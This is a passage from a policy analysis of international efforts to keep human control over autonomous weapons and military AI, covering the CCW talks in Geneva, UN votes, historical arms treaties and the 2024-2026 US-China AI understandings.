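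Norway also borders Russia, but it remains in the landmine treaty. Its border is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres, so Finland would lose more from the ban. Geography doesn't explain every withdrawal, because Estonia left while saying it had no plans to use the mines. Its defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the countries of the region should decide "in solidarity and coordination" (Euronews, 2025). An article on ReliefWeb argues that the withdrawals were meant more to show determination than to add a means of defence. Estonia's decision probably owed more to its alliances than to a military need for mines.

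Domestic politics can change the estimate even when the threat stays the same. American landmine policy has shifted back and forth between presidents, although each had the same Korean border to help defend. Lebanon joined the treaty during the period covered by ABC News' report, despite its long conflict with Israel across a disputed border. Old minefields have killed and injured people in Lebanon for decades, which may have made its government more willing to give up mines.

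## How has the general human control standard fared?

Every narrow limit takes a particular weapon away from some country, so governments argue about whose weapons to restrict. A general duty to keep humans in control of lethal force does not target a particular weapon, and each army can look for its own way to comply. Diplomats have discussed such a duty in Geneva since 2014. In 2026 they agreed on weaker wording about human control than most of them had supported a year earlier, and they failed to open treaty negotiations.

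### The case for a duty

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that diplomats were wrong to start by trying to define autonomous weapons. Arms control has usually begun with an object, such as a landmine or a tank, that negotiators can define and then ban or count. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that almost any weapon can have, and its parts may be spread across a network. Sauer would therefore regulate how armies use force, requiring them to keep meaningful human control over it.

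Sauer divides an attack into six steps: finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the damage. Machines already do some of this work without worrying many people. Most of the concern is about selecting and engaging, because a machine that performs those two steps has taken over the decision to use force.

A general duty of human control does not go out of date when the technology changes, unlike the 1899 rule on gas projectiles, which did once an army released gas from cylinders instead. It applies equally to a gun from 1980, a drone from 2026 and a weapon not yet invented.

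The general human control standard is also harder to evade by relabelling. An army that programs its drones to attack rifles can say that it does not target people. But no human has chosen the soldiers who die, so the army has still broken a duty to direct each use of force. Using the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia while apparently looking for propane tanks would have broken that duty too.

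The duty to understand each use of force can cover even software that fires nothing. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Washington Post reported that American forces used a chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about one target every minute and a half. If a human ordered each strike, no autonomous weapon took part, so the duty would apply but a ban on such weapons would not.

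Finally, a duty of human control can vary with the circumstances. In Sauer's comparison, a frigate's defences can fire by themselves and still count as controlled if they attack only incoming missiles, for short periods, over open sea, but a human who understands the situation should trigger every shell a tank fires in a city. A rule that a person must approve each attack would treat the two alike and leave the frigate exposed.

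This flexibility is also the standard's main weakness. Sauer concedes that no single standard of meaningful control fits every case and that the idea is more abstract than a ban on landmines. An army cannot escape the duty by renaming its targets, but it can interpret "meaningful" loosely. Sauer also observes that the debate began with worries about machines targeting humans, and that a weapon's targets matter most. The narrower ban rests on the same distinction between targets, so even a leading advocate of the general duty relies on it.

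### How the words changed, 2013 to 2025

CCW members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then moved the discussions to a Group of Governmental Experts made up of national delegations. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text.

In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. One of them, quoted in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Responsibility is much easier to keep than control, because a commander can be answerable for a drone that nobody was directing. Germany still described the principles as politically binding, while Russia maintained that existing law was enough.

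The members failed to agree on anything stronger at their December 2021 review conference. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states opposed to a ban. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group's options still ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures.

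Fourteen governments, most of them Latin American, proposed a complete draft protocol in 2023. They held that the law of war already requires meaningful human control. That November, CCW members instead told the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the experts work on the contents of an agreement while their governments put off deciding whether it would be binding.

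The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it during the talks. By 2025 its central phrase was "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states endorsed. The phrase is a compromise between governments that wanted meaningful control over every weapon and those that thought the right level of involvement depended on the situation. It is also close to the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive.

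States could support the human control standard because they interpreted its effect differently. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the law of war implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States regarded them as useful guidance, not a legal requirement. India and Israel had different reservations, asking whether the requirement applied to a weapon's design, deployment or use.

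Governments also disagreed about which weapons the text would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal". Most others wanted to drop it, because keeping it might exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, Britain and others thought "select" was enough and feared that adding "identify" would exclude too many weapons. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to the states' interests in a broad or narrow agreement.

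Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Britain were not among them. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters a year later.

### The expert report of September 2026

The draft report of July 2026 still had four paragraphs of prohibitions, and the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep them. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general renewed their joint appeal from 2023 (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The 2023 appeal asked states to ban autonomous weapons by 2026.

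The experts' last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the final day that diplomats were unsure they would reach any agreement. The experts did adopt a report that day, but only after heavy cuts.

The Washington Post described those cuts on 26 September, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen. According to NV's summary of the Post's account, American and Russian diplomats worked on the draft behind closed doors for roughly 15 hours. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the usual size of a delegation, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes.

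The two countries had the experts remove requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that their users take ethics into account, and that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The verification requirement was one of the parts of the draft closest to a bright line, because checking a target is a definite act while predictability and reliability are matters of degree, though an army could still have met it by having someone glance at a screen for twelve seconds.

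凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese article on the same investigation, adds that several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive. Washington may therefore have objected less to the conditions than to being held to them by an international text. The Pentagon was revising the directive at the time, so Washington may also have wanted to avoid making international commitments that it planned to drop from its own policy. Neither the State Department nor Russia's foreign ministry answered the Post's questions, so both explanations are guesses.

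The wording on human control also became weaker, according to the Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the wording that remained. Under it, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, suitably limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

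"Command and control" is a weaker standard than control over an attack, because an army has command of all its units. If an officer orders a launch and the drones then choose their own targets for an hour, the army could argue that it has met the standard. The 2019 principles already contained a similar phrase.

The states that wanted a narrow definition also did well. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify a target, as well as select and lethally attack it, without an operator's intervention. It leaves out attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the time.

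But the definition is oddly broad in other respects, as the lawyer Aurel Sari shows in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together", and whether a combination counts depends on what it can do. In a network where any sensor might supply the next target, many devices could be part of an autonomous weapon for a few minutes. Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended such wide coverage. As this example shows, when a rule covers weapons not yet invented, nobody can say in advance what it covers.

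The ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on any prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly restated general principles. It still wanted a future protocol to contain the two bans it had proposed in 2021. It said the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not appear in the report.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that day that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting binding controls. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

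They could choose from several plans, which 日本時事新聞 compares. In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that governments could apply such a text immediately, without waiting for ratifications, and revise it as technology changed. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of negotiation. Under a middle plan, the experts would have negotiated a binding protocol by 2028, meeting for 15 days a year.

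A clear majority backed the middle plan early in the week. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Swiss news report reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also gives a figure of nearly 100. If all 98 belonged to the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its 128 parties.

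The table follows Løvold's account of how the plan changed during the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
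| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Most of these changes were concessions by the majority to bring in Russia and the United States. By two in the morning the majority had given up its demand that the instrument be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

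The final mandate requires the experts to draft, by consensus, an instrument on how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can implement that law. They will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. Its report must recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the group works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

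This is still a small advance on the 2023 mandate. The experts will now write the instrument itself, and the conference endorsed their September elements as the starting point. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators said it was better than nothing. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The ministry's description is generous, because the experts could fulfill the mandate without adding any new obligation.

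### China's position

In an account of the conference, Løvold names Russia and the United States as the states that blocked a treaty and does not mention China. China's formal position is more favourable to a treaty than theirs. It has spoken in favour of a binding protocol since 2016 and of a ban on using a very narrow class of weapons since 2018. But in 2025 it sided with the United States and Russia on keeping the word "lethal", and it did not join Brazil's group of 42. On 29 October 2026 it abstained when a UN committee voted to call for negotiations.

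China's conduct therefore gives little evidence that it wants a treaty soon. With two other powers ready to say no, Beijing could officially support a ban without having to show how much it would accept. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes further and argues that China and the United States are both abandoning efforts to limit AI weapons. That fits their refusal to endorse the REAIM text of February 2026. But abstaining is a weaker signal than voting against, and China might still sign a protocol that left its own definition intact.

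### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. Austria and other states have sponsored one on lethal autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which considers disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly votes on them.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
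|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for the resolutions stayed almost level while the sponsors asked for more. The first resolution mainly requested a report from the secretary-general, and the latest called on CCW members to negotiate. However, some of the agreed language places no new limits on governments. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon they cannot use lawfully, which is true by definition.

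The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. It made the same switch on a separate resolution about military AI in general. Klare reported that the United States said this resolution risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Both switches came after the change of president in January 2025, and the phrase "human control" had not become any vaguer in the meantime.

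### Vagueness, consensus or refusal?

Vagueness does not seem to be the main reason the standard failed. If it were, opponents should have pressed for sharper wording. India and Israel did raise questions of that sort in 2025, but in September 2026 the United States and Russia removed one of the clearest requirements in the draft and left general phrases in place. On the last night in November, the argument was about the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions", which don't concern how much an operator must understand.

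Vagueness probably made the standard easier to weaken. Negotiators moved from "meaningful" control to "context-appropriate" control, and then to command and control, and at each step a delegation could tell itself that it had kept the main idea. They could not have weakened the rule "no autonomous weapon targets people" so gradually. But a clear rule can also be left out of a text entirely, as this one was in September.

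The consensus rule explains more, since with majority voting the members would almost certainly have opened negotiations on a protocol. They may still be able to. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the conference that states could make a formal proposal if consensus on a mandate failed, and Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Bruun and colleagues mention other routes, such as the General Assembly or a separate treaty like the one on landmines.

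A different voting rule would not have bound the states that matter most in a rivalry, though, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. A majority could have written a strong protocol, and the United States and Russia could have stayed out, as they did with the landmine ban. Even under the consensus rule, the same forum banned blinding lasers in 1995, when no army badly wanted them.

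The best-supported explanation is therefore that major powers refuse to be bound. Sauer predicted this difficulty in 2021. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon and armies could find partial substitutes for landmines, but they expect autonomy to help across a whole force. The United States opposed any new legal limits in its November 2026 paper, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" for a text that might never bind it. Both governments could take these positions without judging whether the human control standard was a good one.

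The rolling text in the GGE on LAWS talks combined prohibitions with general duties, and negotiators treated them as a package, so the talks do not test a general standard against a narrow one. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, records the experts' understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Russia's objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" also covered both kinds of rule.

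Most of the prohibitions under discussion required case-by-case judgment, so they were not bright lines. Many states favoured banning weapons that an army cannot use lawfully and regulating the rest. Under such a ban, somebody has to judge whether a given weapon could be used lawfully, in which places and against which targets. A ban on unpredictable weapons raises the same difficulty. The ban on targeting people came closest to a bright line, and it did no better than the others.

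A fairer test would be a separate text containing only that ban, without duties of supervision. Any delegation could propose one when the experts meet in March 2027. The United States and Russia might well refuse it too, since both want to keep their options open in land warfare, but they would then have to reject the ban itself.

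## Do narrow agreements lead to wider ones or take their place?

A treaty that only banned autonomous weapons that target people might get past some of the deadlock in Geneva. Many campaigners would still hesitate to propose it, because they fear that governments would sign it, announce that they had dealt with killer robots, and do nothing more. They worry that a narrow agreement uses up the will to reach a wider one, while others think it makes a wider one more likely. Older treaties offer some evidence for both views. The United States and China have also had two years to build on the sentence about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima.

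### How a small agreement could help or hinder a larger one

Negotiating even a modest agreement gives officials practice and teaches them whom to call on the other side. If the agreement sets up regular meetings, they can raise the next proposal there. A modest agreement also gives supporters of a wider rule an argument. A government that insists on a human decision before any nuclear strike has accepted that some decisions should not be left to software, so it has to explain why software may decide to sink a ship with 300 sailors aboard.

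A narrow agreement is also supposed to build trust, but it can do so only if each side can see the other keep its word. Neither Washington nor Beijing can observe whether the other is keeping the Lima commitment, so they would learn very little about each other even from ten years of perfect compliance.

The ceiling argument rests partly on the limits of public attention. Most people who worry about military AI picture a machine starting a nuclear war, and a president who has publicly ruled that out can claim to have acted. A narrow agreement can also weaken the bargaining position of states that want a broad treaty. If other states want only the easy part, these states can refuse to agree to it without the rest, but they lose that leverage once the easy part is settled separately. An explicit list of forbidden acts also encourages governments to treat anything not on it as permitted. Finally,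 a government needs the consent of its own armed forces, and it may win that consent by promising them more of whatever the agreement doesn't restrict.

### Why a perfect record may mean little

In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states keep most of their treaties even though punishment is rarely used, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people assume. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, disputed that conclusion, arguing that compliance looks good largely because states tend to sign treaties that require little change in their behavior. They called a treaty "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. States usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

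The earlier example of states A and B, which showed how much detection a limit needs, can illustrate their point. Let *b* be what each state gains per round from having the limit, and *c* what a state gains by cheating for one round. The other symbols keep their meanings: *d* is the chance of an alarm when a state cheats, *f* is the chance of a false alarm, and δ is the value of the next round relative to this one. If a single alarm ends the limit for good, a state holds back as long as

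c ≤ δ(d − f)b / [1 − δ(1 − f)]

which rearranges to

d ≥ f + c[1 − δ(1 − f)] / (δb)

The table uses invented gains, with δ at 0.9 and *f* at 2 per cent.

| Agreement | Gain from the limit (*b*) | Gain from cheating (*c*) | Share of cheating the rival must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 15% |
| Deep | 4 | 20 | 68% |

If each state can catch 60 per cent of the other's cheating, the shallow and moderate agreements will hold but the deep one will collapse, even though it is worth the most to both. Governments that foresee this will not sign the deep agreement, so the treaties in force will all be well kept. An outsider may wrongly conclude from this record that the same two states could keep a more ambitious treaty.

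The Lima statement is about as shallow as an agreement can be. Even if no government lets software order a nuclear strike in the next decade, that will be poor evidence that the same governments could keep to a limit on drones.

This argument weakens the case for narrow agreements as a way to build trust, but it does not show that they block wider ones. In a later article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compared two ways to reach a deep agreement. One is to admit every state on weak terms and tighten them later. The other is to start with the few that want strict terms and let others join when ready. They expected the second route to produce deeper cooperation, because in the first, reluctant founding members can resist tightening the rules.

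### Nuclear tests, germs and landmines

Three treaties show what can happen after governments agree on part of a problem.

| Narrow agreement | What it left out | Wider agreement | Position of the leading military powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Underground nuclear tests | Comprehensive ban, opened for signature in 1996, not in force | The United States and China signed but have not ratified |
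| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The United States, Russia and China joined |
| CCW landmine protocol, 1996 | Most uses of anti-personnel mines | Ottawa Treaty, 1997 | The United States, Russia and China stayed out |

By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and protests had spread to many countries. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete test ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union offered two or three. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but did not ban underground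 tests.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped the fallout from American and Soviet tests, and most of the public pressure against testing faded as a result. To win over his military chiefs, President Kennedy had promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing it.

Supporters of a complete ban made some use of the partial one. Its preamble committed the parties to seek an end to all test explosions. In 1991 a group of members tried to turn it into a complete ban through its amendment procedure, but the United States and Britain opposed them. Scientists who had been meeting in Geneva since 1976 worked out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect underground tests, and the 1996 treaty relies on such a network. That treaty still needs ratification by several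 states, including the United States and China. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year about American allegations that China has resumed testing.

The partial test ban probably did not prevent a complete ban in 1963, because the dispute over inspections had already blocked one. It may well have delayed a complete ban afterwards, since people were much less inclined to protest against nuclear tests once the fallout no longer reached their children's milk.

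Negotiators on biological weapons argued openly about whether a narrow treaty would prevent a wider one. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies valued chemical weapons more and would be slower to give them up. The Soviet Union and its allies objected that a separate treaty might intensify the race in chemical arms. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and as a compromise, the 1972 convention obliged its members to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons.

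Governments opened that agreement for signature in January 1993, nearly 21 years later. By then Iraq had used gas on a large scale against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and the United States had resumed making chemical weapons after a break of 18 years. The clause kept the subject on the agenda in Geneva, but horror at Iraq's attacks, the end of the Cold War and Moscow's new willingness to admit inspectors probably did more to produce the treaty. Still, the Soviet warning of a permanent gap proved wrong, and the chemical treaty has the inspection system that the biological one lacks. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the biological treaty until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

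The landmine protocol of May 1996 was followed soonest by a wider treaty, which came about because the protocol disappointed so many people. CCW members had negotiated it by consensus, and it let armies keep using anti-personnel mines if metal detectors could find them and those laid outside fenced, marked areas destroyed themselves. States could delay meeting some of the requirements for nine years. About forty governments already wanted a complete ban. Canada invited them to Ottawa that October, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by proposing that they sign a treaty there by the end of the following year. They signed it in December 1997, after negotiations outside the CCW in which no single state had a veto.

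The Ottawa Treaty started with the states that wanted strict terms, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would recommend a year later. Its strictness also kept out the states with the largest stocks of mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted the weak 1996 protocol but not the ban. The protocol therefore led to a ban for most of the world, but the major military powers went no further than the protocol. It also still applied to five of Russia's neighbours when they left the Ottawa Treaty in 2025 and 2026.

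The three cases differ in how much visible harm the narrow agreement left behind. The partial test ban removed the fallout people feared, and demand for a wider ban fell. The landmine protocol removed very little of the harm, and campaigners could show photographs of new victims every month. A promise about nuclear launch is unusual because there were no victims to begin with. It addresses the danger people find easiest to imagine, but leaves no visible reminder that AI is still spreading through warning systems and conventional weapons. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the Lima statement also has no clause requiring further talks.

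Three well-known cases can't establish a general rule, particularly when nobody can say what governments would have done without the narrow agreements.

### From Lima to Washington

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before the Lima statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as mismatched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the Americans outlined shared risks while the Chinese complained about export controls on AI chips.

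The two governments did not build on Lima soon afterwards, though one would expect them to have done so if it was a stepping stone. In the spring of 2026, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) was still urging Trump to put the subject on the agenda, and it suggested measures to prevent accidents without placing unrealistic limits on military technology. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to hold a government dialogue on AI. That was eighteen months after Lima, under a different American president.

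The details came in September, when Xi paid a state visit to Washington. Shortly before the visit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent's explanation that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

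Each government again published its own account of the summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of outcomes.

| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
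| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel between the governments | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two texts match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese list does not use it. The difference may only be branding, but it would matter if the two governments ever wanted to write a rule about "SI". "Artificial intelligence" covers simple software as well as the most advanced models, so they would need to settle whether "SI" includes a drone with a cheap processor.

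Neither passage defines an incident, which could mean an AI agent that breaks into a foreign bank by mistake or a naval drone that rams a frigate. The Chinese list separately mentions that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

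In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These plans concern the safety of advanced AI in general, and the officials who prepared them, Bessent and He, mostly negotiate over trade. The Lima statement had little traceable influence on the talks, although Xi used its phrase "human control" again in Washington, which Lonergan hears as an echo of Lima.

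### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen, during that year's summit of Pacific economies. The next day, back in the United States, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding about military AI. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried from Reuters, he worded it in three ways:

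- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It presents this statement as Xi's own view, though it records other points, such as an action plan for the relationship, as agreed by both sides.

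In Lima, two official texts carried the same sentence, but after Shenzhen one side offered a cabinet member's recollection and the other a general remark. By 5 December, neither government had published a joint text or supplied the explanation that Udinmwen had found missing in late November. Beijing has not publicly contradicted Bessent. Chinese officials may think Xi's sentence already covers military decisions, or Bessent may have made a loose conversation sound firmer than it was.

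Bessent's three wordings would also have different effects, as four invented cases show.

| Case | Humans involved in any military decision SI makes | No autonomy for major military actions | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentry gun fires at a patrol by itself | Forbidden | Allowed, too small | Allowed, too small |
| An officer launches a thousand drones, which choose targets for a day | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
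| Software answers a cyberattack by shutting down the rival's power grid | Forbidden | Forbidden if this is "major" | Forbidden if this is a "major operation" |
| A president orders an invasion on an AI system's advice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The wording that covers any military decision would ban much of what both armed forces are building. It would even ban the Phalanx gun in its automatic setting if the gun's software counts as SI. The wording that covers launching an operation would ban almost nothing, because presidents and generals are unlikely to let software start a war for them. Bessent used both wordings in one interview, which suggests the two leaders did not discuss the difference.

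### The Shenzhen understanding under the five tests

A useful limit should be easy to notice, definable, observable, not too burdensome and hard to erode. The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the nuclear line on most of these criteria.

A line defined by the word "major" is not very conspicuous, because "major" is a matter of degree. A planner in Beijing trying to guess where Washington draws the line would have to choose whether to measure by the number of weapons, the number of deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of a wider war. The rule "No AI decides on nuclear use" does not depend on degree.

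"Involved" is even harder to define than "major". A general who signs an order in the morning is involved in what the drones do that afternoon, and so is an operator who watches thirty strikes an hour and could stop any of them. If involvement only requires a human somewhere in the sequence, every army already complies, because someone has to switch the weapons on. If it requires a human to understand and direct each attack, the agreement becomes a requirement for meaningful human control and raises all the disputes about that standard.

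A rival could usually see that a major operation had begun, more easily than it could detect a change in nuclear launch software. But it could not see whether a human had been involved. If 200 Chinese drones attacked an American supply ship, the crew would know at once that the attack was serious. Beijing could then name an officer who it said had approved the attack, and the United States could not tell whether the claim was true.

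How much the understanding would constrain the two sides depends on how they read it. If it promises only that humans will decide when to start a war, it requires almost no change in behavior, and both sides will keep it for the same reasons they would keep the Lima commitment. A promise covering every large attack within a war would be deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because the side that waited for approval could lose a battle over Taiwan. Both governments would then have a strong reason to fall back on the less demanding reading, and nothing in the published record would contradict them.

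That also makes the understanding easy to erode. A commander who wants more autonomy can get it without breaking the understanding, by describing one large attack as forty small ones or by counting an earlier approval as human involvement.

The understanding therefore covers much more than the nuclear line does, including conventional war and perhaps cyberattacks, but it is less of a bright line. Although its slogan sounds narrow, it is closer to a general standard. This complicates the hope that narrow agreements grow, because the commitment became vaguer as its subject widened between 2024 and 2026.

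### The declaration with Russia

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration, so the three governments were able to agree on a common text. The full version in People's Daily's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) covers reform of the United Nations, supplies of petroleum products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI.

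In the nuclear paragraph, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. A sentence on human control over nuclear use would have fit naturally there. Two of the three countries had already accepted one, and including it would have brought in Russia, which has a far larger nuclear arsenal than China. Nobody has explained the omission. The drafters may not have thought of it, or Russia may have objected, as it did at the United Nations in 2025, that the subject belongs in wider strategic talks. If Russia did object, the new dialogue would be a suitable place to raise the subject.

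A statement shared by rival states does not reliably lead to wider agreement. The Arms Control Association notes that Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985, and that the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Washington and Moscow signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles two years after the 1985 statement, but within weeks of the 2022 statement Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability. The words were the same both times, so what followed must have depended on something else, mainly whether the two governments already wanted better relations.

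The 2026 declaration sets out no steps to limit arsenals. Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate, which could be a small opening. But China's last nuclear talks with the United States ended over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the new dialogue could end the same way.

### Confidence-building or a substitute for a treaty?

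Lonergan, writing two weeks before Shenzhen, classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to lead to war. Lonergan thinks people should not judge them as arms control. They would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between the two, and they have no enforcement or verification.

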